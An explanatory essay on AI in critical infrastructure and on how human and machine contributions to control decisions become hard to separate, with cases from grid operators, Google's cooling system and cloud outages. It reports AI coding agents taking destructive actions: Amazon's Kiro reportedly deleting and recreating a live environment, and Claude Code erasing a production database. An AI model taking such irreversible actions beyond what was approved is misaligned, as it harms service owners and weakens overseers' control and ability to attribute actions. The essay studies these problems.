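# AI in critical infrastructure and the problem of telling machine decisions from human ones

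## How infrastructure is controlled and where AI has entered

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm a society: electricity, water, transport, communications, finance and cloud computing. Machines have long helped people run these systems. A relay can disconnect an overloaded power line without human involvement, and its action is easy to explain afterwards because an engineer set its rule in advance. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes the explanation harder. Software that has learned from data now forecasts demand, sorts alarms, recommends actions to staff and, in some plants, changes equipment settings itself. After an accident, investigators may have no clear way to tell which part of a decision came from a person and which came from a machine.

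Such a decision lacks separability. A decision is separable when an outsider can establish what the human and the machine each contributed, and what would have happened if either had been absent. Separability depends largely on engineering: which devices stand between a sensor and a switch, where the AI sits among them, and how much it can do without a person.

### From the sensor to the control room

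Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment, as opposed to office computing. In an electricity substation, sensors measure quantities such as the current in a line. A local controller, a small rugged computer on the site, reads the sensors many times a second and applies simple rules, such as opening the breaker if the current stays above its limit for too long. The readings also go to supervisory software, usually a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, which collects data from many sites and sends commands back to them. The operator, who runs the equipment from a control room, can use this software to see an alarm, check the state of the surrounding network and open a breaker hundreds of kilometres away.

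The widely used Purdue Model sorts these systems into levels, from the physical process at the bottom to the company's office network at the top. The table follows *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other security agencies.

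| Level | What sits there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, and actuators such as valves and breakers | Supplies the data for training predictive models and for spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance load or hold a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA, distributed control systems, operators' screens | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
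| 3: site-wide supervision | Databases of past readings ("historians"), production management software | Predictions of maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office IT | Language models and AI agents for business processes; analysis of plant and office data for threats |

The table shows where AI fits, but the agencies list established and merely possible uses together, so it can't be read as a count of actual deployments. Levels 0 to 3 use predictive models trained on sensor readings. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are mostly used at levels 4 and 5, sometimes with data exported from the plant. To keep a barrier between these two groups of levels, CISA and its partners advise infrastructure companies to push data out of the OT network to the AI and to avoid giving the AI a standing connection into the network. With that design,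 a language model in the head office can affect a pump only if a person reads its output and acts on it.

The barrier is becoming less clear because some suppliers now sell controllers and meters with AI already inside, so a company can acquire AI at level 1 by replacing a device. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), Idaho National Laboratory's survey of American electricity companies, gives the example of Itron, a smart meter maker that is adding Nvidia processors to a platform supporting more than 13 million devices so that models can run in the meter itself. Small utilities may know least about what they have installed, because they tend to buy their tools rather than build them and seldom have the bargaining power to ask for changes.

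A Purdue level describes where a piece of software sits, not how much authority it has. A small model in a level 1 controller may shift load with nobody watching, while a far more capable language model at level 4 may be unable to move anything. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025), written by a group that includes staff of two European grid companies and the Swiss railways, provides a more useful scale for authority. At the low end, AI gathers information and perhaps suggests a decision, and a person carries out every action. In the middle, human and AI can each observe, decide and act, which works only if each can track what the other is doing. At the high end, the AI executes whole functions by itself, and the operator arranges those functions into tasks and intervenes when something fails.

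AI's role ranges from decision support, where it forecasts, ranks or recommends and a person acts, to direct control, where it changes equipment settings itself within set limits.

### One switching decision, and who is responsible for it

A power line can carry only so much current before it overheats, and a grid company has to stay within that limit even if another line or a power station suddenly drops out. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues) describes how engineers deal with congested lines today. They can change how the grid is connected, pay power stations to produce more or less, limit consumption, or use batteries. They draw on experience to come up with possible remedies and try them one after another in a simulator, with little help from automated assistants.

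They also have limited time. Every remedy has what the same researchers call a last time to decide, which is the deadline minus the time the remedy needs to take effect. If a line will disconnect itself at 15:00 and a switching sequence takes ten minutes, the operator has until 14:50 to choose it. A power station that takes an hour to change its output needs its instruction by 14:00. The longer the operator deliberates, the fewer remedies remain.

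Switching is the cheapest remedy on the list, but its options are the hardest to search. Electricity spreads over all available paths according to their physical properties, so nobody can steer it down a chosen line. When an operator opens a line or rearranges the connections inside a substation, the flows redistribute across the nearby grid. Engineers have discussed using this to relieve congestion since the 1980s, according to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025). Grid companies still rarely do it, because finding a good arrangement for a given situation requires a search too large for a person, which makes it an obvious task for a computer.

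Suppose an AI tool forecasts an overload on line A and recommends opening line B, which will shift power onto line C. The operator looks at the simulation, finds it reasonable, and sends the command. Forty minutes later, line C fails and a town loses power. People will then ask who was responsible, which can mean several different things.

A party's causal responsibility for an outcome depends on how much difference its contribution made. Judging this requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Without the tool, the operator would have searched by hand and might have found the same plan, paid a power station to cut its output, or run out of time. Without the operator, the tool could not have opened any line, so line A would have overloaded and its relay would have disconnected it. Both were therefore causes, but their shares remain largely undetermined. The tool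 made almost no difference if the operator would have chosen line B unaided, whereas an operator who accepts whatever appears on the screen contributes almost nothing. In both cases, the control system's log may contain the same entry, with a time, a user name and a command to open line B.

Accountability is the duty of an identifiable party to explain a decision and face the consequences. An organisation can assign it in advance. Mussi and colleagues note that grid companies do this through operational rules that name a lead operator, by territory or by escalation to management. The operator who switched line B is therefore accountable, however much the tool turns out to have contributed.

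Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. It may fall on the infrastructure company, on the supplier of the tool, or on nobody if no law or contract covers the case. A company can owe money for an outage even if none of its staff made a mistake.

Designers of these tools sometimes treat accountability as if it also settled whether a decision was human or machine. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) presents an assistant for this kind of switching. The assistant suggests several changes with their projected effects, and the operator evaluates them and confirms one for execution on the live grid. The design leaves the last step to a person, with the stated aim of preserving human control and accountability. The confirmation does establish who is accountable, but it doesn't help separate human decisions from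 machine ones, because the confirmed action looks the same whether the operator weighed five options for ten minutes or accepted the first one immediately.

In the same work, the software agent had first learned to run a grid without a human, and the researchers then placed it inside an advisory tool. Its degree of authority therefore depended on how they chose to connect it, and someone could later change that connection without retraining anything.

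### Forecasts, alarms and advice

Forecasting is the most established use of AI and gives it the least authority. ERCOT, the company that manages about 90 per cent of the electricity load in Texas, reports in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) that it has deployed two forecasting tools. One predicts how much charge the batteries on its grid will hold. The other predicts the consumption of large flexible loads, which are big customers that can raise or lower their demand at short notice. Both forecast the next two hours in five-minute steps, and the next day and week in hourly steps, with an update every hour. The main forecast is the average of seven machine-learning models, and a separate neural network adds a forecast for some extreme weather.

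An AI forecast doesn't control equipment, but it can shape an operator's decisions. For example, an operator might arrange extra reserves for the evening because a forecast suggests the batteries will be empty. If the forecast was wrong and the record shows only the operator's action, the decision will look like poor human judgement. A company can easily measure the forecast's error by storing the forecast and comparing it with what happened. Few other uses of AI in a control room have such a built-in check.

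Alarm handling goes further because the software affects what the operator notices. American control centres already analyse fast grid measurements for dangerous oscillations, but machine learning for flagging anomalies in this data is still being explored, according to Stewart and colleagues. Wildfire monitoring is further along. Utilities in California run models on data from temperature and smoke sensors near their lines, and a high-risk flag can trigger a control action, either a change in protection settings or the shutdown of a line.

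ERCOT's own work on anomalies concerns prices. Its staff check the results of the real-time electricity market for errors, most of which come from faulty input data. The fixed rules they use are slow and have let some problems go undetected for more than six months. A machine-learning replacement was in development in August 2025. The rules' poor performance is a strong reason to replace them, but false alarms are a risk. CISA warns that they add to operators' mental load, distract them and can lead to further human error.

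Grid operators and utilities are also adopting AI assistants that work with text. The California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's grid, is piloting Genie, a system for handling outage reports. Its operators traditionally read through large amounts of structured data and free-text reports, often under time pressure, to work out how planned and unplanned outages will affect the grid. Genie extracts the relevant terms, connects them with weather and equipment data, and answers in ordinary language. Southern California Edison has deployed Project Orca, a chatbot that lets its telecommunications network engineers query manuals and fault tickets. Stewart and colleagues, who describe both systems, recommend that companies strictly validate such answers because an error in technical guidance could have serious consequences.

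ERCOT lists language models only as a potential tool for the main control room. It suggests they could read grid measurements, spot problems and recommend emergency steps, such as cutting off some customers to keep power on for the rest. The obstacles it lists are too little training data from the field, no safety guardrails, a poor fit with the physics of the grid, and security rules that make cloud services hard to use.

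GridMind, a research system from Argonne National Laboratory, is an attempt to get around the physics problem. It consists of several specialised AI agents. One schedules power generation, for example, while another uses a weather forecast to simulate a hurricane and identify equipment that might fail. Language models coordinate the agents and handle communication with the operator. Established engineering programs calculate the numbers, and the system checks them before anyone sees them, so that a language model cannot invent a voltage. The paper *GridMind* reports consistently correct results in tests on standard grid models with several commercial language models. The laboratory presents the system as a step towards a future control room, but the tests do not show how an operator would use it at night with a storm approaching.

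The most instructive tool in service is GridOptions, at the Dutch grid company TenneT. Leyli-abadi and colleagues call it the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission company's control room, though later in the same paper they call it one of the first. It looks up to 24 hours ahead and proposes ways to prevent congestion, mainly by switching. Its AI is a search method that generates many plans and keeps a set that differ from one another and strike different balances between the security of the grid and the complexity of the plan. The tool then lists the advantages and disadvantages of each. Its designers chose this form because an operator who can only accept or reject a single recommendation may rely on it too much or too little. They hope that evidence for and against several options will draw on the operator's own expertise. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology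 Control* credits the tool with showing that even simple switching strategies could reduce line congestion by 10 to 20 per cent.

Operators using GridOptions carry out every action themselves. The first version covers only a limited area and set of remedies, and it has a simple interface that does not connect to the other support tools in the control room. TenneT plans to consider more advanced forms of interaction only after the tool has proved reliable, robust and explainable.

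Operators cannot yet enter a plan of their own and compare it with the tool's, and this matters more for separability than the points above. The designers want to add this feature to help operators learn and stay motivated. It would also record what the operator planned to do before seeing the tool's answer, and hardly any control room has such a record. In the example of line B, that record would help considerably in telling the careful operator from the one who presses the button.

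Railways and air traffic control leave fewer decisions to machines than their reputation for automation suggests. The Swiss Federal Railways' control system monitors traffic in real time and offers routing options to dispatchers. Such traffic management still relies heavily on conventional mathematical optimisation. In air traffic control, Mussi and colleagues report that supervisors alone decide how to split airspace into sectors and when to merge them, using information scattered across several platforms. The railways are exploring systems, still at the research stage, that would detect a delay, choose a new schedule and put it into effect, with a supervisor adjusting the priorities.

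### Direct control

Direct control by AI remains rare in power grids. Stewart and colleagues write that companies are still cautious about fully autonomous optimisation for safety reasons, and cite Entergy Louisiana as a notable exception. Entergy's system uses smart meter data to predict which local transformers are close to failure, then reroutes power or sends out crews. It has reportedly prevented 536 outages and more than 48,000 minutes of interruption. These figures are encouraging, but they combine decision support, such as a crew replacing a transformer that a model flagged, with direct control, such as the network automatically isolating a fault and rerouting power. They also don't separate the effect of the AI from that of the conventional automatic switching many utilities already have.

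Google's data centres are a much better documented case, in which AI went from advising on a task to controlling it. The servers in a data centre need constant cooling, which takes a great deal of electricity. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for pumps, fans and other cooling equipment, and staff decided whether to apply them. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) put the savings at around 40 per cent of the energy used for cooling.

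The operators pushed for the next step. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that they had learned some good practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but that carrying out its recommendations took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether they could have the savings without the manual work. The same request will naturally come up wherever a tool gives frequent and usually sound advice, so this kind of decision support may not be stable.

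The 2018 version takes a snapshot from thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and the software picks the one that uses the least energy while meeting a set of safety constraints. It sends these settings to the data centre, where the local control system checks them against its own constraints before applying them.

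Google gave the system eight safety mechanisms. The software estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence. It checks its choices against a list of constraints that operators write, and the local controller runs a separate check. If the system still breaks a constraint, control passes automatically and smoothly to a neutral state. Operators can switch from AI control to conventional rules at any moment. Google also confined the system to a narrower range of settings than the equipment allows, accepting smaller savings as a result. Over nine months, the improvement over past performance rose from 12 to about 30 per cent as the training data accumulated.

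Accounts from the time differ on who was in charge. MIT Technology Review wrote that the algorithm was managing the cooling "all by itself", while Gamble and Gao said that the operators were always in control. Both descriptions fit, because the software chose each setting within boundaries that people had chosen, and people could switch it off.

Machine and human decisions are in one respect easier to separate under this arrangement than when a person accepts a recommendation. While AI control is on, the software chooses every new setting within the boundaries, and people contribute by setting those boundaries, turning the system on and not turning it off. An investigator could work out most of this division from a record of the mode and the limits in force. One operator, Dan Fuenffinger, was amazed to see the system save energy by using winter weather to make colder water than usual. His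 surprise is also decent evidence that the software was causally responsible, because it suggests that the staff would not have done the same by themselves.

Google's system still appears to be running. Data Centre Magazine (2026) described it in the present tense in January, but a trade magazine's profile is weak evidence of the limits now in force. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) found in August that data centres increasingly use AI for cooling and report double-digit savings, but that the figures are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to savings at another site. The best-known benchmark is still Google's from 2016, when people applied the settings by hand.

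In early 2022 Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, used AI to run a distillation column for 35 days at a plant of the chemicals company JSR. The controller was based on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. Staff had previously adjusted the column's valves by hand because conventional controllers could not manage it well. ENEOS Materials, which took over the business, adopted the controller for regular use in 2023. The controller had continuous command of the valves, but only on that one column.

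CISA and its partner security agencies advise companies to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve, or can stop, what the machine does. They worry that a problem can escalate before an operator notices it. Where AI does change control logic, they want safety thresholds or independent sensor readings that bring a person in, and a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT environments. All of this guidance is voluntary. Google's design meets a good part of it without a person approving individual settings, which suggests that firm limits and a reliable fallback can provide some of the protection people expect from human approval. Cooling is a forgiving process, however, because temperatures drift over minutes, while a fault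 on a power line can spread in seconds.

### Agents that change software infrastructure

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions through software tools. CISA's table places agents on business networks, safely away from valves and breakers. That makes sense for a water company, but a cloud provider's business network is much harder to distinguish from the systems that deliver its service, because many of those systems are software. Engineers run a cloud service by editing configuration files, changing access rights, and creating and deleting databases and virtual machines, and an agent with an engineer's permissions can do the same. Amazon and press reports gave different accounts of how far such an agent was to blame for a December 2025 outage in Amazon's cloud business.

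Google could state in advance what its cooling system was allowed to change, because it had a list of the equipment and a permitted range for each item. An agent told to fix a fault in a service has no such list. It may read logs, rewrite a setting, restart a component and delete something that looks redundant, in an order nobody chose beforehand. The person who gave the instruction approved the goal, but someone else, perhaps months earlier, granted the permissions that made each step possible.

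The physical safeguards are also missing. A cooling plant has a local controller whose own limits can block a bad command, but a command to delete a database will run unchecked unless an engineer has added a safeguard, such as a second approval or a delay before the deletion takes effect. If the agent works through an engineer's account, the system may record its commands under the engineer's name, which is why the agencies ask companies to give AI its own identity in their logs.

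## How machine and human contributions become mixed

In the earlier example, an operator opened line B because a tool had forecast an overload on line A. Between the current sensor and the breaker, the decision passed through a forecast, a list of remedies, the operator's judgement, a user account and a control system. Human and machine contributions can merge at any of these stages. They can also merge earlier, when a model learns from operators' past choices, or outside the company, when other firms' software reacts to the same grid.

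### The operator chooses from a prepared list

*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents for Real-time Congestion Management* (2025) describes the steps of a decision that involves both an operator and an AI assistant. The operator monitors the network in five-minute steps and tries to anticipate problems a few hours ahead. AI functions either trigger an intervention or sort situations for the operator to solve. The assistant then recommends a remedy, with its predicted effect and a level of confidence. The operator can accept it, ask for more information, or look for another remedy by running simulations manually or using a second piece of software that explores alternatives.

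The AI influences the outcome before it recommends anything, because operators may never make a decision about a situation it fails to flag. It can influence the outcome again after the operator rejects its recommendation, if the operator then searches with the exploration software. The input data also affects the outcome. Missing and wrong readings are common in real networks, and changes in the data too small for a person to notice can mislead a machine-learning model.

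GridOptions, the Dutch congestion tool, greatly narrows the choices before an operator sees them. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues describe a first version in *GridOptions Tool* that covers nine substations in one part of the 110-kilovolt grid. Lines meet in a substation at metal bars called busbars, and operators can split the substation electrically by opening a coupler between two bars. Each evening, the software calculates the next day's power flows for every permitted combination of splits. Its designers excluded layouts with more than three open couplers and those in which the failure of one element would cut off part of the grid.

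A filter named after the game Tetris then keeps the layouts that stay within safe limits for the longest stretches of the day. From these, the software builds plans, each a sequence of layouts from morning to night. It scores the plans on five objectives, which cover line loading, the number of open couplers and the amount of switching. Since nobody can say exactly how much each objective should count, it repeats the search with many random sets of weights. Finally, it groups the plans by the substations they affect and picks a few from each group, so the operator sees about 20 to 30 plans.

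A list of plans gives the operator a much better choice than a single recommendation, and the operator may know something relevant that was not available to the software. Picking one is a real choice, but only among options that passed filters somebody else set. Every plan on the list rearranges substations. Paying a power station to reduce its output might have been safer that day, but the operator would have to think of it without the tool's help.

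TenneT's staff chose the nine substations, the limits and the objectives, consulting operators regularly. Such choices can change. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from TenneT and its partners, uses four objectives, and a plan that ranks well on one set of objectives may rank worse on the other. The list is therefore partly the work of the engineers who decided months earlier what a good plan looks like.

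If line C fails after the operator picks a plan, the control system's log will contain the command but not the other plans or the ones that the filters removed. NESO, which operates Britain's electricity system, found that tools of this kind remain in test environments or give limited support in control rooms, and are not integrated with control systems such as SCADA. The recommendation and the command are therefore in separate records. GridOptions saves its plans to a database, so TenneT could reconstruct the list if it keeps the data long enough. But TenneT could not tell from the list which plans the operator read, or what the operator would have tried without them.

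### The machine acts before anyone can check

*AI-Driven Stabilization in Power Grids through Controlling Line Admittances* (2026) tests software that responds to the loss of one line by adjusting how readily other lines carry current. On a simplified model of the UK grid, the software reduced frequency fluctuations by 53 per cent on average and did not respond to negligible disturbances. The researchers have not yet fully validated it with the systems that grid companies use for dispatch. If a company adopted it, nobody could approve the adjustments one by one, because the disturbance would end before an operator could understand the first one.

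Machine and human decisions become hard to separate when a company's procedures describe a person as supervising a system that the person can't follow. Speed alone doesn't cause this, since a relay is also fast and its actions are easy to tell from a person's. The log might record that AI control was on, that a named operator was on duty and that the operator did not intervene. The operator may have agreed with the actions, or may still have been reading the first alarm when the last breaker moved, but a reader could easily take the log as evidence of consent in either case.

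AI agents complicate matters further because they act in sequences. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) presents GridDebugAgent, which repairs faults on a simulated network, such as a line carrying more than its rated load or a voltage more than 5 per cent from its normal value. The agent examines the network, applies a remedy such as changing a generator's output, recalculates the flows and checks what is still wrong. It can repeat this loop up to 50 times.

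Suppose each round took six seconds on a real grid. All 50 rounds would take five minutes, and an operator who needs two minutes to check a switching action could check only two of them. These times are invented, but any agent that works much faster than its supervisor will produce a similar mismatch.

By round 30, the agent has switched lines and moved generators, so an operator who takes over then faces a different problem from the original one, and some of the original remedies are gone. The operator's next command is a human decision about a situation that the machine created. The log will list 29 machine actions and then a human one, the last before the failure. That makes it easy to blame the operator, who becomes what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for a system they had little control over.

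### The machine acts under a person's name

Cloud companies usually grant permissions through roles, which are named sets of permissions that a person or a program can take on. The system records commands under the role, so an agent's work can end up under an engineer's name.

The best-known dispute over such an arrangement concerns Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track and manage their cloud spending, was interrupted in one of the company's two regions in mainland China. Two months later the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that the interruption had lasted 13 hours and involved Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding agent. According to The Decoder's summary of the newspaper's account, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had allowed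 Kiro to make certain changes, and the agent determined that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment".

The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. Amazon employees spoke of a second outage in recent months, which involved a different tool, Amazon Q Developer. A senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

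In an unusually sharp reply, Amazon attributed the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It said it had received no customer inquiries about the event, which affected a single service in one of its 39 regions. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that the company called the involvement of AI a coincidence and said that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro by default requests authorisation before taking any action. Amazon called the claim of a second AWS outage entirely false. A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the second event had taken place elsewhere within Amazon, so the denial was about where the event happened.

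Cost Explorer is a tool for looking at bills, not critical infrastructure, and customers' computing, storage and databases kept running without it. A separate AWS outage in October 2025, which Amazon blamed on a bug in its automation software, did far more damage, disrupting services such as Snapchat and Venmo for 15 hours. The December case is useful because the dispute is about roles and permissions, which cloud engineers also use to manage services that a great deal depends on.

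The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Amazon says the deletion was possible because the role had excessive permissions, while the newspaper's sources say the agent came up with the plan to delete the environment. The agent could not have carried out that plan without the permissions. An engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment by hand, as Amazon says, but causal responsibility depends on whether the engineer would have done so. Deleting a live system is a drastic way to make a change, and Amazon did not address in its reply how likely a person was to choose it.

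Amazon still has a good argument. People decide what an agent may do, and an agent with no power to delete the environment would have caused no outage, whatever it planned. AWS introduced mandatory peer review and staff training only after the incident, which The Decoder finds awkward for Amazon. This is weak evidence against the company, because AWS had reason to introduce peer review whether the outage came from a careless person or from faulty software.

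Knowing whether Kiro asked for permission before the deletion would resolve much of the dispute, but neither Amazon's statements nor the press reports settle this. If Kiro asked and the engineer agreed, a person approved the deletion, perhaps after only a glance. If the engineer had set Kiro to proceed without asking, no person chose the deletion. A log that records commands only by role would contain the same entry in both cases.

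Human and machine contributions are easier to separate in a smaller accident, mainly because the person involved described it candidly. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to update a website. Because of a small setup mistake on his new laptop, the automation failed to distinguish what was real from what was safe to delete, and it erased the live site and a database holding years of course material. Grigorev, who later recovered the data, wrote that he had relied on the agent too much and had removed safety checks by letting it both make and execute the changes. He made the setup mistake and delegated the work, and the agent carried out the deletion.

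Amazon faced a similar argument about its shopping website in March 2026. The site had four high-severity incidents in one week, and shoppers could not check out for six hours during one of them. An internal document for a meeting about the problems originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop as its retail website crashes*, reports that the reference was gone by the time of the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which had seen both versions. Nolan credits CNBC with reporting the deletion.

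Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company said the underlying cause was unrelated to AI, because its systems had let a user error spread further than it should have. It also denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who work with AI. However, *Amazon calls engineers to address issues caused by use of AI tools*, from Tom's Hardware, relays a report that senior engineers would now have to approve AI-assisted changes.

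The deletion shows a weakness in how the company tracked AI's role. People were working out that role after the event, in a briefing document that anyone with access could revise. If engineers had noted the AI's part when they made each change, both sides would have had a record to check. The deletion proves little about the incidents, because whoever made it may have been removing a mistake or an embarrassment, and the reports don't establish which.

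Even in the incident that Amazon concedes, the tool's contribution is hard to separate from the engineer's. An engineer who read the outdated wiki directly might have made the same mistake, in which case the tool made no difference, or might have noticed that the page was old. The log of the engineer's commands doesn't show which would have happened, and the same problem arises with an operator who acts on a bad forecast.

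An employer that sets targets for AI use is also partly behind an engineer's choice to hand a task to an agent. Amazon's leadership had set a goal of 80 per cent weekly use for Kiro and was closely tracking adoption, according to Engadget. Amazon has since revised its guidelines for software engineers to put results for customers ahead of how much AI they use, as Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook for an era when AI writes the code*.

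### Operators and models learn from each other

The cases so far concern what happened on the day, but a tool may also have helped form the habits of the operator who opened line B. In the framework by Leyli-abadi and colleagues, this kind of influence is a design goal. Operators are meant to learn from the AI, and learning from operators' actions is one of the AI's core functions. Most of this has not yet reached control rooms. The same researchers say that joint learning needs further development before GridOptions can offer it.

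Suppose that operators working without a tool open line B in 60 out of 100 similar overloads. The company trains a tool on these records, and the tool recommends line B every time because it is the most common choice. Operators then accept the recommendation without thought in half of the cases and decide for themselves, as before, in the other half. In the next 100 overloads, the records will show line B opened 80 times, 50 because operators accepted the recommendation and 30 because they chose it themselves.

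In the records, operators now appear to favour line B much more strongly, though none of them has changed their mind about it. If the company retrains the tool on these records, the tool will learn partly from its own earlier advice, mislabelled as human expertise. The log will show operators and software in close agreement. This could be because the software imitates the operators well, because the operators follow the software, or because both reached the right answer independently.

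Over some years, operators pick up the tool's preferences, and some lose the skill of searching by hand. New colleagues may never have worked without the tool. It then becomes hard to say what the human would have done alone, and knowing this is half of what separability requires. The company could switch the tool off for a week and watch the operators work, but the tool would already have helped to train them. A perfect recording of every screen and click would not solve this problem, because the tool influenced the operators before the recording began.

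GridOptions is less exposed to the loop than a tool that learns from past decisions, since it finds its plans by calculating power flows. Its developers also compare new plans with strategies that operators already know, and report a significant improvement. That comparison will become less informative over time, because the tool is meant to find solutions that operators have not used before, and these become known strategies once operators adopt them. A later version would then be compared with the advice of an earlier one. TenneT could preserve the original comparison with fairly little effort by keeping a dated record of the strategies its operators knew before they began using the tool.

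### Several companies' systems react to one another

A decision can pass between machines even inside one company. *RestoreBench* (2026) tests AI agents on a simulated grid. One agent diagnoses why the calculation of power flows has failed and proposes a manoeuvre, but it cannot query or simulate the grid. A second agent, which can do both, turns the proposal into a concrete action and previews the result on a copy of the grid. A bad outcome could come from the diagnosis or from the way the second agent translated the proposal, and a developer who saves both agents' messages can try to find out which. If two companies ran the agents, each might hold only half of the exchange.

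Many companies act on the same power grid without telling each other their reasons. In *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a working paper for the research organisation RAND, Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) modelled what might happen as more of these companies adopt AI. They adapted an existing game model with two types of player. Generating companies choose how much power to produce and aim to keep their costs low. Load aggregators, which supply power to consumers, choose how much consumption to take on and aim for high revenue. All players lose heavily if total production and total consumption don't match. The researchers measured success by overall welfare, which is the aggregators' benefits minus the generators' costs and the penalty for any mismatch.

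In each round, random faults cut some companies off from the communication network. The model then selects one company at random, and if that company is still connected, it may change its plan. The probability that it picks a particular action *a* is

P(*a*) = exp(*T* · *u*(*a*)) / Σ exp(*T* · *u*(*a*′))

Here *u*(*a*) is the company's payoff from action *a*, given what everyone else did in the previous round, and the sum runs over all the actions it can consider. The company nearly always picks the best action when *T* is high, and chooses more randomly when *T* is low. Any action could be chosen, however bad it is.

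The RAND team let AI change four things, one at a time:

- **Range:** a company with AI can consider every possible action, while the others consider only actions close to their current plan.
- **Speed:** a company with AI gets to update its plan more often.
- **Connection:** a company with AI is half as likely to lose contact with the network.
- **Accuracy:** a company with AI has a higher *T*, so it picks the best option more reliably.

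They gave each ability to between one and about a dozen companies of each type and ran every combination 50 times, for 1,000 rounds each. More speed, better connections and greater accuracy did no comparable harm, and the grid settled into a stable state. In this model, companies that acted more often but in small steps caused no collapse, which is notable because fast machines are a common worry.

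Giving companies a wider range of options had a different effect. With a few AI users, welfare rose towards its highest level and mostly stayed there. With more AI users, welfare rose faster, but more runs then dropped to a much worse state. In the team's version of the original game, where every company could consider every option, no run that settled in this state recovered.

The size of the mistakes explains this result. A company without AI considers only small changes, so its errors are small and the next company can usually correct them. A company with AI considers every possible change and will occasionally make a huge, foolish one. The next company to move may be the wrong type to compensate, may not be allowed to change its own plan by enough, or may blunder itself. The companies without AI therefore limited the damage. Efficiency fell when three conditions were all met: AI could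 choose from an unrestricted range of actions, a large enough share of companies used it, and clearly inefficient choices were possible. When the team confined AI users to small changes, the grid stabilised at a loss about a fifth as large as in the bad state, though it did not reach the best one.

These results are suggestive at most. The team could not fully reproduce the original model's results and tested only one algorithm. The model contains no overloaded lines or cascading failures, which are what grid companies fear most. Its companies without AI differ from the others only in considering fewer options, which is a simplistic way to represent human judgement. The simulations don't test the paper's recommendation of human oversight, because no player in the game reviews another's decisions. They more directly support its other proposal, restricting the actions open to AI.

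RAND used the model to measure welfare rather than assign blame, but it also illustrates the problem of separability well. After a collapse, one company's log would contain a very bad move, and other companies' logs would contain reasonable moves that failed to repair the damage. The effect of the bad move depends on how many other companies had adopted AI and what they did next, but the first company's records don't contain that information.

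Investigations become harder still when suppliers update their models. A log may show which product recommended opening line B but not which version, and investigators who feed the same data into the product a month later may get a different recommendation. Outsiders can also change a product. McLaughlin reports in *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool* that a hacker inserted malicious code into Amazon's Q Developer, although AWS said that no customers lost data. To replay the afternoon when line C failed, investigators would need every model that acted on the grid, in the version used at the time, including those of companies that never knew they were involved.

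## What human approval adds to a decision

Before line B opened, an operator looked at the tool's recommendation and sent the command. Many companies rely on this step to keep a machine's decisions under human control. The value of this approval depends on how much the operator could have changed and on whether operators notice when the advice is wrong.

### Three kinds of human involvement

Human-in-the-loop arrangements differ widely. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies them using the oracle machine, an idea from computability theory. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer. In the paper, the program is the software together with the procedures around it, and the outside source is a person, who may be wrong or inconsistent.

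The software's question to a person counts as real only if the answer can change which results are possible. It doesn't count if the software ignores the answer or reaches the same result whatever the person says. An emergency stop doesn't count either, because it ends the process without a result.

In what the researchers call trivial monitoring, the person gets no real questions from the software and can only let it finish or stop it. Without the person's help, the software computes what mathematicians call a total function, which gives an output for every input.

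In an endpoint action, the software submits one real question at the end of its work and uses the answer as the result. This corresponds to a many-one reduction, which turns a problem into a single question for the oracle.

In an involved interaction, the software and the person go back and forth over several substantive questions, often with no fixed limit. This corresponds to a Turing reduction, which can consult the oracle repeatedly and compute between answers.

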